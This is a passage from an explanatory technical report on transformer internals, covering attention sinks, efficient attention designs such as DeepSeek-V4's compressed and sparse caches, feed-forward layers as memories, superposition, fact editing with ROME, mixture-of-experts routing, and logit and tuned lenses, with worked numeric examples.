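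To suppress sinks, the gate also has to respond to the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates computed from the current activations suppressed sinks with little effect on prediction quality, while gates that were fixed or depended only on the position or the token did not suppress them. This fits the view that sinks are off switches, because whether a head has anything useful to copy depends on the context.

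DeepSeek-V4 uses a different remedy. Training gives each head an extra score that belongs to no token, and the model includes this score in the total by which softmax divides. The arithmetic is the same as with the invented opening token, but no real position has to take the leftover weight, and the weights on real positions can add up to almost zero.

This explanation is incomplete. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters each and found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. They did not reproduce the published effect of adding gates. Models this small are weak evidence against results from one with 15 billion parameters, but the result on training objectives suggests that sinks form partly because of what the model has to learn. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), higher learning rates and strong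 weight decay (a training rule that keeps weights small) also produce stronger sinks.

### Why attention weights do not explain an output

A picture of the attention weights can mislead readers about which words the model based its answer on. With attention sinks, for example, the position with the largest weight may contribute almost nothing.

Ferrando and colleagues explain that attention weights alone don't measure how much each position contributes, because they don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Position j adds a_ij x_j W_OV to the residual stream. Suppose that one position has a weight of 0.8 and its vector, after multiplication by W_OV, has length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the position with a quarter of the weight contributes five times as much. Better measures use these lengths,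 or the distance between each contribution and the head's total output.

Even a correct measure for one head is incomplete, for two reasons. First, in a middle layer, the vector at "webs" also reflects earlier words, so a head that attends to that position may be copying information about any of them. Second, later layers can amplify, transform or cancel what the head adds. In the example with Mary and John, the attention weights of the last group of heads show that the model copied "Mary", but not that other heads had steered it away from "John". Researchers need ablation or patching to find out whether a word or head affected the answer.

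### Making attention cheaper

Attention takes more computation as texts get longer, because each head compares every position with all earlier ones. Twice as much text means about four times as many comparisons. The stored keys and values also take up more memory. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 64 heads of width 128, and stores each number in two bytes. One token's keys and values then occupy 2 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 60 bytes, or about 2 megabytes. A million tokens would need about 2 terabytes.

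The simplest way to reduce the cache is to let several heads share keys and values. If the 64 heads share 8 sets, the cache shrinks to an eighth of its size, about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens. Each head keeps its own query, so heads in a group can still attend to different positions, but they have to use the same keys and values.

DeepSeek-V4 goes further and stores a single vector per entry, which all heads in a layer use as both key and value. Rotary encoding is meant to affect only which entries a head attends to, but when the key is also the value, it rotates the content too. The model therefore rotates part of each head's output back by the angle of the current position, so that the remaining rotation depends only on the distance between that position and the entry's.

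Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with an earlier model, compresses the content of each entry. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) summarizes the method as projecting keys and values into a shorter vector and storing that vector. Each head can use its own weights to extract keys and values from this shared vector, so the heads can differ more than if they shared finished keys and values. However, they lose any information that the shorter vector can't hold.

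Both methods still keep an entry for every token. DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighboring tokens, using a learned weighted average. Some of its layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, and others store one for every 128. In the first kind of layer, a small scoring network called an indexer picks the entries that seem most relevant, and the heads attend only to those, which is called sparse attention. With a million tokens of text, a layer of this kind in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 250,000 entries and uses 1,024 of them. The layers that merge 128 tokens have fewer than 8,000 entries and use them all. The heads in both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

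DeepSeek reports that with a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the cache of the company's previous model. This saving loses detail, because the cache keeps a distant word only as part of an average. If the indexer gives that entry a low score, the heads in that layer can't attend to it at all.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model in which layers also share keys and values with one another. Only 4 of its 40 layers compute keys and values for the full text. Most of the others reuse them, often along with the earlier layer's selection of entries. This sharing and four-bit storage reduce the long-range cache to 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. Increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per generated token by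 only a quarter.

The base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on a benchmark of long documents. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 44.7 with a cache about four times as large. This suggests that the extra compression did little harm, but the comparison isn't clean, because the new model also has almost twice as many parameters and was trained on more data. DeepSeek warns that selection errors may cause failures in cases its tests did not cover.

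Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state that it updates with each token. In a toy version, each key is two numbers and each value is one number. To store the value 5 under the key (1, 0), the model adds 5 × (1, 0) to an empty state, which becomes (5, 0). To read a value, it takes the dot product of the state with a query, so the query (1, 0) returns 5.

Now the model has to store the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A method called the delta rule first reads the state's current value for this key, 3. It then multiplies the difference, 7, by the key and adds the result to the state, which becomes (9.2, 5.6). The new key correctly returns 10, but the old one now returns 9.2 instead of 5. Full attention would have kept both pairs intact. A real state is a large matrix and can hold many pairs before they interfere this badly, but its capacity doesn't grow with the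 text.

Hybrid models therefore mix linear and full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. Kimi Delta Attention is a linear method that uses the delta rule and also lets old information fade, at a separate rate for each row of the state. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, it improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points over an older linear method with a single rate per head. These tests compare two linear methods, so they don't measure how much worse a hybrid performs than a model with full attention in every layer.

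Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has a similar ratio. Rizwan and colleagues, citing its developers' report, say that 69 of its 93 layers are linear and 24 are global, so only about a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows. The model has to use those 24 layers to recall a distant passage exactly.

### What gets lost in long texts

Even full attention has trouble with long texts, because all the tokens share a total weight of 1. Suppose one relevant token has a scaled score of 5 and all the others have 0. The relevant token gets 60% of the weight among 100 others, 13% among 1,000, and about 0.015% among a million. To get 60% among a million, it would need a score of about 14. Sparse attention reduces this dilution by excluding most of the other tokens, which helps as long as it doesn't exclude the relevant one.

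Where a fact appears in the context also affects how well a model uses it. Rizwan and colleagues cite work showing that models answer well when the fact is near the beginning or end and worse when it is in the middle. Later studies found the same pattern in questions that combine several facts, and larger drops in performance in languages other than English. Gates may help models handle long contexts. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a gated model scored 58.8 on a retrieval benchmark at 128,000 tokens, beyond its training length, while an ungated one scored 31.7. But in Rizwan and colleagues' small models, the strength of the sink and the preference for certain positions changed independently, so removing sinks does not necessarily make a model use its context more evenly.

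On a test of retrieval from long contexts, DeepSeek-V4, which uses one of the efficient designs, performed stably up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. The size of a context window therefore limits how much text the model can take in, but it is a poor guide to how reliably the model will find a given sentence. Such scores also don't show whether a retrieval failed because a head attended to the wrong position or because a compressed entry no longer contained the answer. Rizwan and colleagues note that the Kimi K3 report likewise gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of where the attention goes.

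## What feed-forward layers add at each position

Once attention has brought information about legs and webs to the vector at "is", the feed-forward step of the same layer transforms that vector. It applies the same weights at every position in the text. In a standard transformer, this step holds about two thirds of each layer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count about 8d² weights for the feed-forward step and 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the vector.

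### One unit at a time

A plain feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x by a matrix, applies a simple function g to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FF(x) = g(x W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out

The two b terms are biases. The original transformer used the function ReLU for g, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Without g, one could multiply the two matrices together in advance, and the layer would do no more than a single matrix. Between the two matrices, the layer has a list of numbers typically four times as long as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each number is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron. The two matrices have d × 4d entries each, which gives the 8d² weights.

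Each unit has its own column of W_in and its own row of W_out. Leaving aside the final bias, the formula therefore splits into a sum over units, in which each unit contributes its activation times its row of W_out. Suppose the vector is (2, 1) and the layer has two units:

- Unit A takes the first number and has a threshold of 1 (a bias of −1). Its activation is 2 − 1 = 1, so it adds 1 × (0, 3).
- Unit B takes the second number and has a threshold of 2. The result, 1 − 2 = −1, is negative, so ReLU sets the activation to zero and the unit adds nothing.

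The layer's output is (0, 3), and the vector at this position becomes (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4).

Many current models use a gated layer instead, which has a third matrix:

FF(x) = (g(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_in) W_out

The symbol ⊙ means the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose one unit's gate takes the first number, its other input takes the second, and g is still ReLU. For the vector (2, 1), the activation is 2 × 1 = 2. For (2, −1), it is −2, so the unit adds its output vector in the opposite direction, which a plain ReLU unit cannot do. For (−2, 1), the gate is closed, so the activation is zero. The usual gated version, SwiGLU, replaces ReLU with a smooth curve, so a unit can still add a little when its gate's input is negative. ApX, a website that lists model specifications, gives SwiGLU as the function in Mistral Large 3. Because a gated layer needs three matrices, developers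 often give it fewer hidden units to keep the number of weights the same.

### Units as memories

The formula resembles that of an attention head, with the columns of W_in as keys and the rows of W_out as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that the inventors of the transformer pointed this out in 2017. But an attention head computes its keys and values from the current text, whereas a feed-forward layer's are weights that stay the same for every text. A feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so its activations don't have to add up to a fixed total, and any number of units can be active at once.

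To find out what such memories contain, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 units per layer. They sampled ten units from each layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each unit most. Graduate students who read these texts found at least one pattern for every unit, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. One unit in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to texts about television shows. Patterns generally concerned wording in the lower layers and meaning in the upper layers.

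The values were harder to interpret. The researchers treated each value vector as a ranking of tokens and checked whether its top token was the one that followed the unit's strongest example. In the upper layers this happened for up to 3.5% of units, a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers it hardly ever happened.

A single unit also rarely determines a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of units were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single unit. The experiment therefore supports describing the layer as a memory made of pattern detectors whose contributions add up, rather than as a table with one answer in each row. The results also come only from the examples that activated each unit most strongly, so they may make a unit seem more consistent than it is at ordinary levels of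 activation.

### Normalization and addition

The worked example left out normalization. Modern models rescale the vector before each attention step and each feed-forward step, which keeps training stable. Early transformers instead normalized the output of each step, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. For (2, 1), the root mean square is √((4 + 1)/2) = 1.58, so with learned factors of 1, the normalized vector is (1.26, 0.63). The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries first.

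The feed-forward layer receives a normalized copy of the residual stream, while the stream itself keeps its original length. In the example, unit A has an activation of 0.26 and adds about (0, 0.8), which changes the stream from (2, 1) to (2, 1.8). If the stream had been (20, 10), the normalized copy would have been identical, so the layer would have added the same amount and the result would have been (20, 10.8). The same addition makes much less difference to a long vector than to a short one. If earlier additions have made the stream longer, a late layer therefore has to produce larger outputs to have the same influence.

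Because layers add to the stream, later ones can build on earlier results. For simplicity, take the vector (2, 4) from the example and ignore normalization. A later unit that takes the second number as input, with a threshold of 3, would have been inactive before unit A's contribution and now has an activation of 1. Another unit might add (0, 1) and strengthen the result. A third might add (0, −3), which restores (2, 1) and removes any sign of unit A's contribution for later layers at this position. The overwritten counts in Venkatesh's experiments are a similar case.

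### More features than dimensions

In the toy layer, each entry in the vector could stand for one property. Trained models seem to represent many more properties, or features, than their vectors have entries. They can do this by assigning features to directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

Three features can share a vector of two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to 0, so a later layer can read A without interference from B or C. When A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot products with A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out and the vector is (0, 0). Superposition works well if features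 rarely occur together, which is true of most topics in text. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn such arrangements when their features are sparse enough. Vectors with thousands of entries have room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference can be much weaker than in this example.

Superposition makes it hard to understand a model by inspecting its units. Ferrando and colleagues point out that g acts on each unit separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with individual units during training. But in practice, many units respond to several unrelated things, and one feature can involve many units. A feature spread across many units may still be a single direction in the vector.

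Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network, trained on a large collection of activations from the model. It has the same form as a plain feed-forward layer, with many more hidden units than the vector has entries:

f = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

The network has to reproduce its input while activating few hidden units. Training commonly minimizes |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of f), where λ sets the strength of the penalty on hidden-unit activity. In the toy case, the ideal result has one hidden unit for each of A, B and C, and the rows of W_dec are their three directions.

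In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and changed the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening some of them, although the company described the collection as incomplete. In later tests, autoencoders with some components fixed at random matched fully trained ones on several standard benchmarks, so a good score does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. A bad choice of how many features may be active at once can also merge features that often occur together. Peng and colleagues suggest using the method to discover unexpected concepts rather than to act on concepts the researcher already has in mind. It is also unclear how much the method improves on the model's own units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the gain in interpretability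 is small.

### How a model recalls a fact

Factual recall needs both attention and feed-forward layers. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the account that Geva and other colleagues proposed in 2023, recall goes roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, attention brings the earlier parts of the name to its last token, "Tower". The vector there can now represent the Eiffel Tower and not just any tower.
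2. Feed-forward layers at that position respond to the assembled name and add information about the subject, such as Paris, France and iron.
3. Meanwhile, information about the requested relation, "in the city of", reaches the last position. In later layers, attention heads copy the matching attribute from "Tower" to the last position, where it raises the score for "Paris".

The causal mask prevents the vector at "Tower" from reflecting a question that comes after it, so for this prompt it makes sense to retrieve several attributes there and select one later. If the question comes before the name, as in "The capital of Ireland is", the model could in principle select the attribute earlier.

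Which component does what is less settled than these steps suggest. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also describes a rival account by Lv and colleagues, in which attention moves the subject itself to the last position and feed-forward layers there work out the answer. Chughtai and colleagues found several mechanisms operating together. As an invented example of how their contributions can combine, suppose one group of components responds to the Eiffel Tower and adds 2 to the scores of both "Paris" and "France", while another responds to "in the city of" and adds 2 to both "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then has a score of 4, and the other two have 2 each. Among these three tokens, softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79, though either group alone would have left it tied with another token.

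### Locating and editing facts

The idea that facts have a location in the model became popular after a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
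3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded activation, or a few neighboring ones, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

Restoring the output of feed-forward layers had the largest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. This fits the second step of the recall account above. Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts there with a method called ROME, which edits the W_out matrix of one middle layer.

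ROME treats the pattern of hidden activations at the end of the name as a key, and W_out as a table that turns keys into outputs. Suppose the layer has two units, which write (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the name "Eiffel Tower" activates both with strength 1. The output is then (2, 1). If (0, 3) means "Rome", the edit has to add (−2, 2) to the output. Splitting this equally between the units changes their output vectors to (1, 1) and (−1, 2), which add up to (0, 3).

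The edit can also affect other subjects. For example, if a subject activates only the first unit, this layer's output for it changes from (2, 0) to (1, 1). ROME reduces such damage by using statistics from a large amount of other text to direct the change toward keys that other subjects rarely use. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several middle layers and can insert thousands of facts.

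In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the success of these edits confirmed what causal tracing had found, as it seemed to. They compared the tracing result for each layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. For ordinary edits, the tracing result gave no useful indication of which layer to edit. The choice of layer alone predicted success much better. It also mattered far more than the tracing result in a version of the editing task that they designed to match causal tracing more closely.

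A likely explanation is that an edit can work at any layer that can add a strong enough "Rome" signal to the residual stream before later components use the result. The edit doesn't have to remove "Paris" from wherever the model first retrieved it. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that it stored the original fact.

Other results weaken the case for a single storage place. Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons", units whose activation seemed to express particular facts. Niu and colleagues found that the same method also picked out units for grammatical patterns, and that changing the units usually shifted probabilities without changing the model's answer. Chen and colleagues found that different wordings of the same fact could point to different units. Wang and Veitch (2025) edited the activations of attention heads and got similar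 results whether they chose the heads by a localization method or at random.

Edits also tend to leave related facts unchanged. A model edited to answer "Rome" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's city may still give France as its country or French as the local language. Niu and colleagues found that edits made with ROME often failed to carry over to synonyms and to reversed statements of the same relation. Repeated edits can also interfere with one another. AlphaEdit, a more recent method, restricts each change to directions that should leave existing knowledge alone. This is meant to limit side effects, but it doesn't show where the knowledge was stored.

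By 2026, part of the dispute had turned out to be about what it means for a fact to be "located" somewhere in a model. A researcher might be able to read a fact from an activation, change the model's answer by intervening on that activation, or change the answer permanently by editing nearby weights. A place that passes one of these tests may fail the others. Sharma and Le, for instance, found that demographic information was easiest to detect in a model's early layers but had its measurable effects mostly in later ones. There is still little evidence on how editing relates to reading. The experiments support a causal role for middle feed-forward layers in recalling facts about a subject, at least in the models researchers have tested, but not the stronger claim that each fact is stored in a single place.

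### Mixture of experts

A plain feed-forward layer uses all its weights for every token, even when most of its units stay inactive. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them. A small set of additional weights, the router, makes the selection:

1. The router takes the dot product of the current vector with one learned vector per expert, which gives each expert a score.
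2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights, for instance with softmax.
3. It runs these experts on the vector and adds up their outputs according to the weights.

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the layer runs only the first two and weights their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27. If those outputs are (0, 3) and (2, −1), the layer adds 0.73 × (0, 3) + 0.27 × (2, −1) = (0.54, 1.92) to the residual stream.

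A large example from 2026 is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4*, lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active. A news.at report, also titled *Mistral Large 4*, cites about 52 billion active parameters from the model card published with the weights. The report describes 128 experts, four of which run at each step, plus a shared expert that always runs.

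If the 128 selectable experts are all the same size, each token uses 1/32 of their weights and all of the model's other weights. For the model to have 1.05 trillion weights in total and use 49 billion per token, the selectable experts must hold about 1.03 trillion, and everything else, including attention and the shared expert, only about 17 billion.

The main argument for this design is that it lets a model have far more weights without a matching increase in computation. A model of the same size that used every weight would need about 21 times as many multiplications by weights for each token. The extra weights give the model more room for knowledge and specialized processing, though they probably help less than the same number of weights would in a model that uses all its weights for every token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* cites "efficient scaling and specialization" in describing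 the smaller model of that name, which also runs four of 128 experts.

The router chooses experts separately for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer, so a single sentence can involve hundreds of different experts. These experts need not specialize by subject, such as medicine or law. When Mistral's researchers examined Mixtral, an earlier model, they found no obvious assignment of experts by topic. The router's choices seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code.

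Running only some of the experts for each token saves computation but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. According to Lautier in *Mistral Large 4*, the model takes up about 610 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight and needs four data-center processors. Serving many users at once also uses most of the experts. If the router chose experts evenly and independently, a given expert in a layer would have a (31/32)^100, or about 4%, chance of having no work in a batch of 100 tokens.

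Routing can become uneven during training because experts improve only on the tokens they receive. An expert that starts slightly better gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets still more, while others remain almost unused. Developers counter this by penalizing uneven use or by adjusting the scores of overused and underused experts. If the correction is too strong, tokens go to experts that suit them less well. Training also provides little information about whether an expert the router left out would have done better, because that expert never ran.

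Uneven routing is also a problem in a finished model. Large models spread their experts over several processors, and if too many tokens go to the experts on one processor, the others have to wait. NVIDIA lists expert distribution and load balancing among the features of its software for running Mistral Large 3. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert processes and skip the excess. The residual stream still carries a skipped token's vector to the next layer, but without that expert's contribution. The choice of experts can also change abruptly. If two candidates for the last place have scores of 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny change in the token's vector can swap them, and the layer's output may then change much more than its input did.

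## How the prediction forms from layer to layer

A model scores the vocabulary once per forward pass, after the last layer. But the vector at a position has the same number of entries in every layer, so researchers can apply that scoring step to the vector from any layer and rank the tokens. The rankings show roughly how a prediction develops, although they depend a good deal on how researchers read the vectors.

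### The logit lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. If h_l is the vector after layer l, then

logit lens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and Norm is the normalization that the model applies just before it. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities as usual. The final vector is h_l plus everything that later layers add, so the lens in effect treats those additions as zero, as Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*

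The one-layer toy model from the start of this report shows how the lens can mislead. Its vector began as (1, 0), became (1, 2) after attention and ended as (2, 1) after the feed-forward step. The unembedding columns were (1, 0) for "8" and (0, 1) for "6". Without normalization, the lens gives "8", then "6", then "8", each with a probability of 0.73. The first "8" matches the final prediction only by luck, since that vector reflects only the word "is". The "6" is misleading too, because the feed-forward step could produce "8" only with what attention had added.

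Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example from a real model in *PatchLens*. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower" in layer 20. When they inserted this vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A lower-ranked token in a reading can therefore matter more for the answer than the top one. The top token may also never reach the output. A participant in one of their workshops tried the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers, but the top token in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

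A more general problem is that middle layers may represent a likely next token along different directions than the unembedding matrix does. The logit lens then returns noise even if the information is there. In one example in *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), the lens showed mostly word fragments until layer 24, although another way of reading the vectors found the two newspaper titles the model was choosing between.

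### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first corrects the vector with a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l, which are different for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(h_l A_l + b_l)

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and adjust A_l and b_l until the reading is as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The model's own weights stay fixed. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For final probabilities p_i and lens probabilities q_i, it is

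sum of p_i × ln(p_i ÷ q_i)

In the toy model, the final probabilities for "8" and "6" are 0.73 and 0.27, and the logit lens after attention gives 0.27 and 0.73. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.46. A tuned lens can reduce it to zero with a matrix that halves the second number and adds the same amount to the first, which turns (1, 2) into (2, 1) and makes "8" the top prediction one step earlier.

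That matrix does the same computation the feed-forward step is about to do, so the lens has computed the "8" rather than found one that was already there. Real feed-forward steps are not this simple, and a real lens can only approximate them, but it can still be unclear whether the lens found an answer or computed it. For this reason, Curth and colleagues prefer the logit lens. They want to know how close a vector is to a form from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what it would become after further processing. The next section discusses a third method, the Jacobian lens.

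### Early guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and grouped each layer's top token by how common it is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. These ten tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at Pythia's first layer and about 33% of the model's final predictions.

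About 80% of the first-layer guesses drawn from the ten most common tokens had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all the guesses of rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues report that later layers overturn roughly 60 to 80% of the guesses made in early layers generally, a pattern they call "guess-then-refine". Early vectors contain little context, so a common token is the safest guess, and later layers replace it once attention and stored knowledge have added information.

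The final word also reached the top at different depths depending on its type. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final token if that token was a function word or punctuation mark. This partly follows from the first result, because if a lens gives "the" in most early layers whatever the prompt, it will be right early whenever the model's final prediction is "the". The researchers found the same pattern when they measured the last time a token reached the top, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since a default guess that turns out to be right never has to change.

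Facts took more layers to predict, and the first token of a long answer took the most. When Pythia gave a correct three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This makes sense for an answer like "New York City", because "City" is easy to predict after "New York".

### From candidates to output

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained tuned lenses for eight newer and larger models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they identified the directions in the residual stream that the lens changes most. They then scored how closely these match the next layer's directions, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they are the same. With a single direction per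 layer, (1, 0) followed by (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8.

From the first layer to the last, the score rose, stayed high and then fell. The two bends in this curve divide the layers into three phases:

| Phase | Average share of layers | Trained lens ranks the final token first | Logit lens does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates appear | 20% | 20% of positions, rising to 35% | about 1% |
| One candidate pulls ahead | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
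| The result takes output form | 21% | still rising | 30% to 50% |

Lombardo and colleagues interpret the first phase as adding several candidates in superposition. In the second phase, the layers strengthen one candidate at the expense of the others, but the logit lens still doesn't reveal it. In the last phase, the layers' additions to the residual stream become up to ten times as long and concentrate on fewer directions, and the prediction aligns with the unembedding matrix.

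In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the middle phase. Of every ten extra layers in a deeper Qwen model, about nine go to the middle phase, one to the first and none to the last. In OLMo, the split is roughly six, three and one. The paper concludes that models use the extra layers mainly to choose between candidates.

The boundaries between the phases come from the geometry of the lens, not from its accuracy, which rises smoothly throughout. The names of the phases are interpretations. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they have shown only that the final token becomes easier to pick out in the middle layers, not that those layers narrow the candidates.

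The two studies' numbers are consistent, although Gupta and colleagues describe early guesses as mostly wrong and Lombardo and colleagues report that the final token is often present from the first layer. If the final token already leads at 20% of positions, about four in five early guesses fail, which is at the upper end of the range that Gupta and colleagues report. Elsewhere in their paper, Lombardo and colleagues give a higher first-layer figure of 28% to 33%. That would mean about seven in ten early guesses fail, which is also within that range.

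### What the lens itself contributes

Both studies depend on trained lenses, which can produce a sensible guess even from a vector that contains no information about the prompt. Suppose a lens is trained on three prompts. The model's final probability for "the" is 0.4 on each of them, and the other 0.6 goes to "spider" on the first, "Paris" on the second and "rugby" on the third. If the vectors in an early layer don't distinguish the prompts, the lens does best by always giving the average, which is 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each noun. It will then rank "the" first on all three prompts, even though the model ranks the noun first each time.

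A lens can also learn which tokens tend to follow one another, as a transformer with no layers would. The first layer's vector still largely reflects the current token, and Lombardo and colleagues trained their lenses on 226 million tokens. Some of the 20% success rate in the first layer may therefore come from the lens itself predicting the next token from the latest words. The logit lens, which is not trained, ranks the final token first at only about 1% of positions in this phase.

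Gupta and colleagues did two main checks for such effects. They first found that the average probability the tuned lens gives to common tokens in early layers matches the average in the final layer. The uninformed lens in the example would also pass this test, so this result is inconclusive. They then retrained the lens for Pythia while reducing the influence of "the" on the training objective by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. This is better evidence that the guesses reflect something in the vectors, though it concerns only one token.

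It seems safe to conclude that early vectors support little more than a guess based on word frequencies and the most recent words. It is less clear whether the model itself makes this guess, with later layers starting from a common word such as "the" and revising it. The logit lens mostly shows rare tokens in the early layers instead, probably because it can't decode early vectors properly.

### Whether there is a layer at which the model commits

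A model's choice is easier to follow on multiple-choice questions because the possible answers are known in advance. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers. On questions with the options A to D, the top-ranked letter then kept changing. When the task was to label reviews "positive" or "negative", "positive" led on average until the last layer.

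The researchers tested this division with activation patching instead of a lens. They copied the vector at the last position while Pythia labeled a review, then inserted it into the same layer while Pythia answered a question with lettered options. Pythia still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but after a patch in a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative", which made no sense as a reply. By then, the vector at the last position determined the kind of answer, and the remaining layers could not restore the letters from the prompt.

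In three of the four models, the change happened close to the layer indicated by the tuned lens. In Llama3-8B, the indicated layer was too late, because tokens such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter ranked among the options.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that each model settles on an answer at one particular layer. The paper applies the logit lens to four models, using 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. It defines the decision layer as the one where the average rank of the eventual answer improves most. This was layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B, or between 56% and 80% of the way through the layers.

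Qwen's accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 26% before the decision layer, about what guessing would give, to 87% from there on, and ended at 86%. Llama's accuracy on the QASC science questions rose from 28% to 59% at the decision layer but reached 74% by the end. The paper's suggestion that one could remove up to 44% of the layers and keep competitive accuracy therefore seems too optimistic for Llama.

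A decision layer always exists, because it is defined as the layer with the largest improvement. Its depth is more informative, because it stayed the same across different benchmarks, with three, four or five options, and usually after fine-tuning. Exceptions included Llama, whose decision layer shifted to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Qwen's accuracy rose more gradually when the labels were roman numerals. The pattern was weaker in a brief test on open-ended mathematics problems.

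The logit lens may also detect an answer only once it is readable in output form. *FunDM* (2026) describes cutting a 36-layer model down to its lower layers and training a new scoring head on top. With 20 layers, the model kept 94% to 95% of its full average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 75% to 76% with 16 layers. Most of the information needed to choose an answer was therefore available by layer 20, a little past the middle, although the trained head may have done some of the remaining computation.

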